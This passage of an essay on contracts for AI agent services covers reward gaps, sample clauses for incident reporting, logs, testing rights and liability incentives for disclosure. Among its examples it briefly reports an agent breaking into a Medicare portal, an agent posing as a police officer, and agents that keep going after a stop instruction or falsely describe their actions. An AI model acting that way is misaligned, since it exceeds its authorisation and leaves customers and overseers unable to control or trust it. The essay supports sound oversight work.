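In one of their examples, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way and the reward function doesn't account for vases, the robot may knock it over. A person paid to carry the same boxes would walk around the vase. Nobody has to write this into the job description, because law and custom supply the missing term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that researchers should try to build AI systems that can fill gaps in the same way.

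The comparison gives good reason to expect trouble from whatever a designer leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a 2020 paper, examined a designer who values many things but rewards only some of them. If everything the designer values competes for the same limited resources, an AI system can keep improving its score by sacrificing the things the reward omits. Under certain conditions, there is no limit to how badly off the designer can end up. Letting the designer revise the reward over time can produce much better results.

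Training a model differs from employing a person in several ways. An employee has interests before signing a contract, which then gives them a reason to cooperate. Training helps form whatever tendencies the model has, and the finished model may not pursue the reward at all. A model also can't sue its designer or take a job elsewhere, so the theory of hold-up is of little use here. A designer can also do things that no employer can, such as making 1,000 copies of a model and watching how each responds to the same temptation.

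Getting a model to follow unwritten rules is harder than teaching it what they are. Today's models have learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal had presumably learned that breaking into a government website is wrong, but it broke in anyway.

The two kinds of contract also affect each other. The provider chooses how to train and reward the model, usually without consulting the customer, but the commercial terms make the customer responsible for what the agent does. If the agent sends an email it should not have sent because its training left something out, the customer is responsible for a gap in a "contract" it has never seen.

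### What to settle now and what to leave for later

The parties can define many duties concerning misbehaviour without predicting what a model will do. They can agree on an address for urgent reports, list the fields that a log must contain, and set a deadline that starts when somebody discovers a problem. Other questions have no good answer until the misbehaviour has happened.

| Subject | What the contract can settle now | What the parties can only judge later |
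|---|---|---|
| Reports | Contact, deadline and minimum contents | Whether an unfamiliar event is serious |
| Records | Contents, storage period and who holds them | Which records explain a particular event |
| Updates | Length of notice and access to a test version | Whether the new model is worse for this customer |
| Suspension | Grounds, contact and time limit for a review | Whether the customer has fixed the problem |
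| Search for faults | A minimum set of tests | How much more to do as models change |

For the questions in the last column, the parties can specify in the contract who decides, how long they have and what happens in the meantime. OpenAI's data processing addendum already does this for new subcontractors that handle personal data. A customer has 30 days to object. If it does, OpenAI must work with it to find an alternative. If OpenAI reasonably judges that no alternative is commercially feasible, or the two haven't resolved the objection within another 30 days, either party can end the affected services. The customer then gets a refund of the relevant prepaid fees.

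The same steps could apply to an update that makes an agent less reliable, but the result would depend heavily on which model the customer used during those 60 days. The provider would have a reason to settle the objection quickly if the old version stayed available, but if the new version took over at once, the customer would bear the risk throughout the discussion and the provider would have little reason to hurry.

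## How to write clauses that reward detection and disclosure

An insurer that buys a large volume of AI services directly from a provider may have enough bargaining power to change the provider's standard contract. Its negotiator needs terms that require the provider to report misbehaviour and give it a reason to comply when nobody else knows about the fault. A lawyer would have to adapt the sample clauses below to the governing law, and every number in them is negotiable.

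### Defining an incident

The definition of an incident should describe what an observer could see the agent do. Finding out whether the cause was a bug, a hidden instruction or poor training can take months, and a definition that depended on the cause would delay notice until then. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also defines incidents by their effects.

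> "Incident" means an event in which the Agent (a) sends, changes or deletes data, spends money or enters a system without authorisation; (b) continues after an instruction to stop; (c) gives a false account of its actions; or (d) does anything else that a reasonable customer would want to know about to prevent or limit harm. An event can be an Incident even if it causes no harm and breaches no security measure.

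The unrequested email to the motorist falls under part (a). Part (d) covers events nobody foresaw, such as an agent that poses as a police officer to get a repair quote. A closed list would be easier for an arbitrator to apply but would miss that event.

A provider may ask to limit the definition of an incident to events that cause harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, give a reason to refuse. They tested a set of criteria for escalating AI incidents on ten cases, including an agent platform that had exposed its database. The exposure caused little harm, but the harm could have been severe if someone had exploited the weakness. The criteria caught this case through a separate test for near misses.

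"Authorisation" is the weakest word in the sample clause. If a clerk tells the agent to "deal with this file", the parties can argue about what the clerk authorised. A schedule of actions that the agent may take without asking would settle most of these arguments, because anything not on the list would count as unauthorised. However, some harmless actions would then count as incidents until somebody added them to the list.

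### Suspicion, confirmation and the deadline

If the duty to report starts at suspicion, the customer gets many false alarms. If it starts at confirmation, a stranger may have forwarded the motorist's medical details before anyone asks for their deletion. The clause can use both triggers:

> A party that reasonably suspects an Incident shall notify the other party within 24 hours if prompt action could still prevent or reduce harm. It shall notify the other party of any other Incident within 72 hours of confirming it, and shall finish checking within ten days of first suspecting it.

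Without the ten-day limit, a provider could put off the second deadline by never finishing its investigation.

Published deadlines for reporting incidents vary widely. The *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024) from the Society for Computers & Law, a British association of technology lawyers, require each side to report a likely link between the system and a serious incident "as soon as possible". The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), written for American healthcare organisations, allows two hours for critical incidents and 24 hours for others. ThoughtRiver, which sells contract-review software, suggests a compromise of 24 hours for security breaches and 48 to 72 hours for accuracy problems.

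None of these sources shows which deadline works best. "As soon as possible" can lead to a dispute about what was possible, while a two-hour limit requires staff on call all night and may produce a notice with almost no information. All of the deadlines also leave a gap, because none starts until somebody suspects a problem.

### Contents and delivery of the notice

> The first notice shall state what the Agent did and when, the model version, the request IDs, who may be affected and what the recipient should do now. The sender shall not wait for missing information. Within 30 days it shall report the cause, or its progress in finding the cause. A notice takes effect when a named contact acknowledges it. If nobody does so within four hours, the sender shall telephone.

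The request IDs let the insurer find the event in its own logs. The parties could instead agree on a single, complete report, which would contain fewer mistakes but might arrive after the insurer's backups had expired.

This clause fails when notices become generic. A provider could write that "the model may occasionally take unexpected actions" and claim to have reported the fault. Requiring the notice to say what the recipient should do next makes this harder, because the provider has to work out what happened before it can give a useful instruction such as "restore any claim files deleted since Monday".

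### Keeping the logs

An insurer that sues over an agent's action must prove causation as well as breach. The law firm Bristows points out that the customer must show that the supplier's breach caused the agent to act as it did, which is difficult because an AI system may not behave the same way twice. Since the event may not be reproducible, the original record matters more than it would with ordinary software.

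> For each action by the Agent, the party named in the Schedule shall keep a record of the instruction, the Agent's permissions, the model version, the action and its result for twelve months. Once either party gives notice of an Incident, both shall keep the relevant records until they have resolved it. If a party fails to keep a required record, the arbitrator shall presume, unless that party proves otherwise, that the record would have supported the other party.

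The presumption in the sample clause adapts an idea from the Society for Computers & Law's *Artificial Intelligence Contractual Clauses* (2023). In that version, the presumption applies only to the supplier, and the customer must still prove causation, which Bristows identifies as the difficult part. The sample clause applies the presumption to both parties and extends it to causation. Under zero data retention, the customer may be the only party with the prompts, so the parties need to set out in the schedule which records each of them keeps.

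Keeping logs for longer makes rare faults easier to find. If an insurer handles 2,000 claims a month, six months of logs cover 12,000 claims and have a 45% chance of containing at least one example of a fault that occurs once in 20,000 claims. Twelve months of logs raise the chance to 70%. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) require the supplier to keep the logs it controls for the whole contract, then hand them over.

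Storing data for longer costs more and increases the amount that could be stolen. One compromise is to keep the list of actions for the full period and delete the claimants' documents sooner. Even then, it may not be possible to tell from the log why the model acted as it did, because the reason may lie in its training.

### Protecting tests and reports

> The Customer, or a tester it names, may test the Agent for Incidents in a test account with invented data, despite any restriction on benchmarking or bypassing safeguards. The Provider shall not suspend the Customer or bring a claim against it because of such a test or a report made in good faith. A test does not reduce any indemnity, and finding a fault in a test does not by itself show that the Customer knew of the same fault in later output.

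The last sentence deals with clauses that penalise careful customers. Twelve Labs' *Bonterms AI Standard Clauses (v1.0)*, a standard form that the video-AI company has filled in, has the same indemnity exclusion as OpenAI's terms for customers who don't use a safety feature. An insurer that switched off a filter for a test could therefore lose its indemnity.

A provider will reasonably want to approve each dangerous test and get advance notice of the test account. The insurer should accept both, and can ask the provider to commit to restoring access within one business day if an automated monitor blocks the account anyway.

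The clause binds only the companies that sign it, so an insurer that buys from a vendor would also need the model maker's permission.

### Faults found at other customers

This is the information that a customer is least able to get for itself.

> If the Provider learns that a model used by the Customer has caused similar Incidents at three or more customers within 90 days, or a serious Incident at any customer, the Provider shall tell the Customer within five business days what the fault is, when it occurs and how to limit it. The Provider need not identify any other customer.

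In the example of 500 insurers, a provider that saw all 50 unrequested emails a month would reach the threshold of three within about two days, while a single insurer would need two and a half years.

Gomez and colleagues found that frameworks that assess each incident separately miss harm that builds up from many small events. For harm that never stops entirely, they recommend reporting abnormal changes in its rate. The provider is better placed than a single insurer to notice such a change. If an update doubled the rate of unrequested emails, the provider's monthly count would rise from about 50 to 100, while a single insurer could take years to be sure the rate had changed.

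The supplier can count only what it sees or hears about, so customers have to report too. The version of the Society for Computers & Law's 2023 clauses that favours suppliers requires the customer to report "any problems and / or unexpected outcomes". In the version that favours customers, a drafting note suggests considering whether the supplier should report safety issues found by other users, but the society provides no wording for this. An insurer could offer to report problems to the supplier in exchange for hearing about safety issues that other users find.

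A provider can defeat the clause by treating every incident as unique. This is harder if the clause groups incidents by what the agent did, such as "sent a message without authorisation", rather than by technical cause.

### Unclear cases and review dates

> If the parties disagree about whether an event is an Incident or a notice was on time, either may ask the Expert to decide within ten business days. Until then, they shall treat the event as an Incident. The parties shall follow the decision unless an arbitrator or court overturns it.

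Both sides could name an engineer as the expert when they sign the contract. If they wait until a dispute arises, the side that benefits from delay could reject every candidate. If the expert works regularly for the provider but only once for the insurer, the insurer should ask that both sides pay the expert equally and that the appointment last for a fixed term.

The Society for Computers & Law also runs a three-month adjudication scheme for technology disputes, using a panel of adjudicators that the society selects. That is quick for a dispute about damages but far too slow for deciding whether to warn a motorist. Its model clause bars a claim if the dissatisfied party doesn't start a lawsuit or arbitration within six months of the decision, so a customer that adopts the clause should track that deadline.

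No list of incidents or permitted actions will stay right for long.

> The parties shall review the Schedules every six months, and within 30 days of a new model version or a serious Incident. If they cannot agree on a change that the Customer reasonably requests for safety, the Customer may end the affected service and recover its unused prepaid fees.

The clause ends with a refund because a right to "discuss" changes achieves little if failed discussions have no consequence. A review every six months suits an agent that pays claims, but an agent that drafts internal memos may need only an annual review. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* similarly ties the frequency of reviews to clinical risk. It also lists a right to approve significant changes to the algorithm. A customer should not use that right to block an urgent safety fix.

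### Making a report cheaper than silence

All of these duties depend on the provider admitting to faults that it could often hide. One more clause changes what it pays:

> If the Provider gives notice of an Incident on time and before the Customer asks about it, the Provider owes half the damages it would otherwise owe for that Incident. Otherwise, the Provider's liability cap for that Incident is three times the usual cap, whether or not the Provider knew of the Incident.

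In the $600,000 contract, the provider would then owe $300,000 for a fault that it found early and reported. With a 10% chance of a fault each year, it would expect to pay $30,000. If the provider never looked, the customer would still trace 30% of faults, but the cap would be $1.8 million, so the provider would expect to pay 10% × 30% × $1.8 million, or $54,000. Looking and reporting would therefore cost the provider $24,000 less than never looking, instead of $42,000 more as under the original terms.

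The clause saves the provider $24,000 a year per customer, far less than the $200,000 cost of a monitoring system. The savings from nine customers with the same clause would cover that cost, and 100 customers would save the provider $2.4 million a year.

The result depends heavily on the chance that a customer traces an unreported fault to the provider:

| Chance of being traced | Never looks | Looks and fixes quietly | Looks and reports | Customers needed to pay for monitoring and reporting |
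|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $18,000 | $6,000 | $30,000 | No number is enough |
| 20% | $36,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 | 34 |
| 30% | $54,000 | $18,000 | $30,000 | 9 |
| 50% | $90,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | 4 |
| 100% | $180,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | 2 |

Reporting costs the provider less than never looking once the chance of being traced exceeds one in six. But as the third column shows, a provider that finds a fault early and fixes it quietly limits the customer's loss to $600,000, so the higher cap makes no difference. At a 30% chance of being traced, silence after a fix costs the provider $18,000 and a report costs $30,000. The clause therefore gives the provider a good reason to look for faults, but not yet to report one it has fixed early.

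The parties could close this gap with a larger discount for reporting. If a provider that reported owed only a quarter of the damages, its expected payment would be $15,000, less than the cost of fixing the problem without reporting it. The insurer would then bear $450,000 of a $600,000 loss in return for a warning that might save its files.

They could instead add a fixed payment for any fault that the provider knew about and concealed. The payment would have to exceed $400,000 in this example. A California court might refuse to enforce it if the amount bore no reasonable relation to the loss the parties expected when they signed.

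Better records help as well, because reporting beats a quiet fix once customers can trace more than half of all faults.

The insurer's best argument in the negotiation is the price. A provider with 100 such customers would need about $14,000 more a year from each than if it did no monitoring under the original terms. Of that, $12,000 would cover the extra liability and $2,000 the monitoring. The increase is a little over 2% of the fee, while the insurer's expected loss would fall from $382,000 to $30,000. These figures come from an invented example, and real monitoring will miss some faults, but the gap between the added fee and the reduction in expected loss leaves plenty of room for error.

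### How the clauses can backfire

A discount for reporting encourages a provider to report everything. If it sent 100 notices a day and each took ten minutes to read, the insurer would need two full-time staff to read them. A broad definition of harm makes this worse. An incident plan published by the City of San José counts even a minor, easily remedied expense as harm and tells staff to err on the side of finding harm. That may work for a city's own team, which can close trivial cases, but not for a contract that gives a discount for each notice. The contract can let the provider report minor incidents in a weekly list and limit the discount to notices that identify the fault behind the loss.

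The opposite danger is that a provider avoids learning anything it would have to report. The higher cap discourages this because it applies even to a provider that knew nothing. That is harsh on one that searched properly and missed a fault, so the parties might keep the ordinary cap for a provider that did the agreed work:

> Each month, and before each new model version goes live, the Provider shall run the tests in the Schedule and search the records available to it for Incidents. It shall report what it searched and what it found, even if it found nothing.

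Lander & Rogers, an Australian law firm, likewise advises customers to require providers to monitor and test agents throughout the contract. If the tests never change, they will eventually measure how well the provider prepares for them. Letting the insurer add a few tests each quarter, without showing them to the provider first, would help prevent this.

The parties can ease providers' fear of creating evidence against themselves by extending the no-admission wording in Anthropic's data breach terms to every Incident. That wording doesn't bind people outside the contract, such as the motorist, who may obtain the notice in a lawsuit. American evidence rules generally stop a claimant from using a later repair to prove negligence, but many courts don't extend this protection to a report about what went wrong. A provider can limit the risk, though not remove it, by putting facts and protective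 steps in the notice and keeping its lawyers' views on liability in a separate document. A clause that tried to hide the facts would undermine the disclosure it was meant to encourage.

Finally, a notice can itself leak personal data or teach an attacker how to exploit a weakness.

> A party may withhold personal data, or details that would help someone exploit an unfixed weakness, but shall still give notice on time and state what the recipient should do. It shall provide the withheld details to the Expert on request.

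Request IDs usually remove the need to copy the motorist's records into an email. The contract should also name a second contact in case the first is the person misusing the system.

A confidentiality clause must not prevent reports to regulators. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's wording protects each party's "obligation to report safety events", which may not cover a report that the law allows but doesn't require. Adding "or right" after "obligation" would cover those reports too.

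### What the published model clauses offer

The council's model clauses come closer than any others written for private contracts to a full duty to report misbehaviour. They cover "AI model failures" and "performance anomalies", and require the vendor to provide logs, help with the investigation and analyse the cause. The sample clause defines neither term, so a vendor could argue that an agent that sent a polite but unrequested email had not failed. The council also warns against inappropriate caps on damages for harm to patients, but its list of exceptions to the cap doesn't include such harm.

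The Society for Computers & Law's 2024 clauses let the parties add their own examples to the AI Act's definition of a serious incident and extend it to suspected incidents. An insurer could list unauthorised messages as an example, even though its claims agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act. The society warns that adopting these duties where the law doesn't require them could be costly.

Other forms focus on who pays for losses. *Pro-Buyer AI Addendum* (Lutz, Rubin and colleagues, 2024), written with an American Bar Association task force, makes the vendor liable for losses even when they result from "unpredictable behavior" by its algorithms. The vendor must also promise that the system will not cause any harm, including economic loss, which few providers of general-purpose models would sign. The addendum does not require the vendor to tell the buyer about misbehaviour, so the vendor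 would still have a reason to fix it without disclosing it.

Common Paper's *AI Addendum*, a free standard form, covers training data, ownership and infringement but has no clause on incidents, monitoring or logs. The same is true of the form that Twelve Labs uses. Each form supplements a main agreement that may contain some of the missing clauses, so a buyer needs to read the form and the main agreement together.

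None of these clauses reduces the liability of a provider that reports promptly. The forms either require disclosure or increase liability, so a negotiator who wants the two to work together will have to write a clause linking them.

*EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* (Wall) reports that private companies are starting to treat the EU's public-sector clauses as a guide to good practice. An insurer can cite this as a precedent, although a provider can answer that voluntary clauses for public bodies are weak evidence of what private buyers get.

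### What a small customer can still do

Most businesses can't negotiate any of this with a large provider. Texas Bar Practice's *Contract Considerations for AI Vendors* (2025), written for lawyers who buy AI tools, advises those without bargaining power to consider how much risk they can tolerate. In practice, that means limiting what the agent can do. A small insurer can let an agent draft emails but require a clerk to send them, which prevents the agent from sending emails nobody requested without changing the contract. It can also set a spending limit, remove the agent's permission to delete files and keep its own log of every action.

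A small customer that buys through a vendor may have more influence over the vendor than over the model's maker. Texas Bar Practice's *Law Firm AI Vendor Addendum* (2025) lets the buyer request documents, certification or audit access to check that the vendor is complying. An article in the National Law Review recommends that the contract state who is responsible when the vendor relies on a model maker whose terms conflict with the customer's needs. A small vendor might agree to pass on any warning within a day of receiving it, since this would be little burden.

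Before signing, the customer can ask the vendor the questions that the Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests about earlier model failures and recalls, and call some of the vendor's existing customers. It should get important answers written into the order form, because many contracts exclude promises made outside the agreement. It should also save dated copies of the terms and technical documentation, since the vendor can change both.

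The Open Contracting Partnership, which advises public buyers, warns that unrealistic demands can prolong a negotiation or make it fail. If a buyer can make only one request, the best choice is notice of faults found at other customers. A small insurer can restrict its AI agent and keep its own logs without anyone's permission, but it can't see what happens at those other customers.

If the provider refuses, small customers can pool what they know. Thirty insurers that each handle 2,000 claims a month would together see about three unrequested emails a month. A trade association could collect the date, the model version and a short description of each event, leaving out claimants' details and anything the provider disclosed in confidence. It could then take the pattern to the provider, which would find it harder to ignore 30 customers with the same complaint than one.
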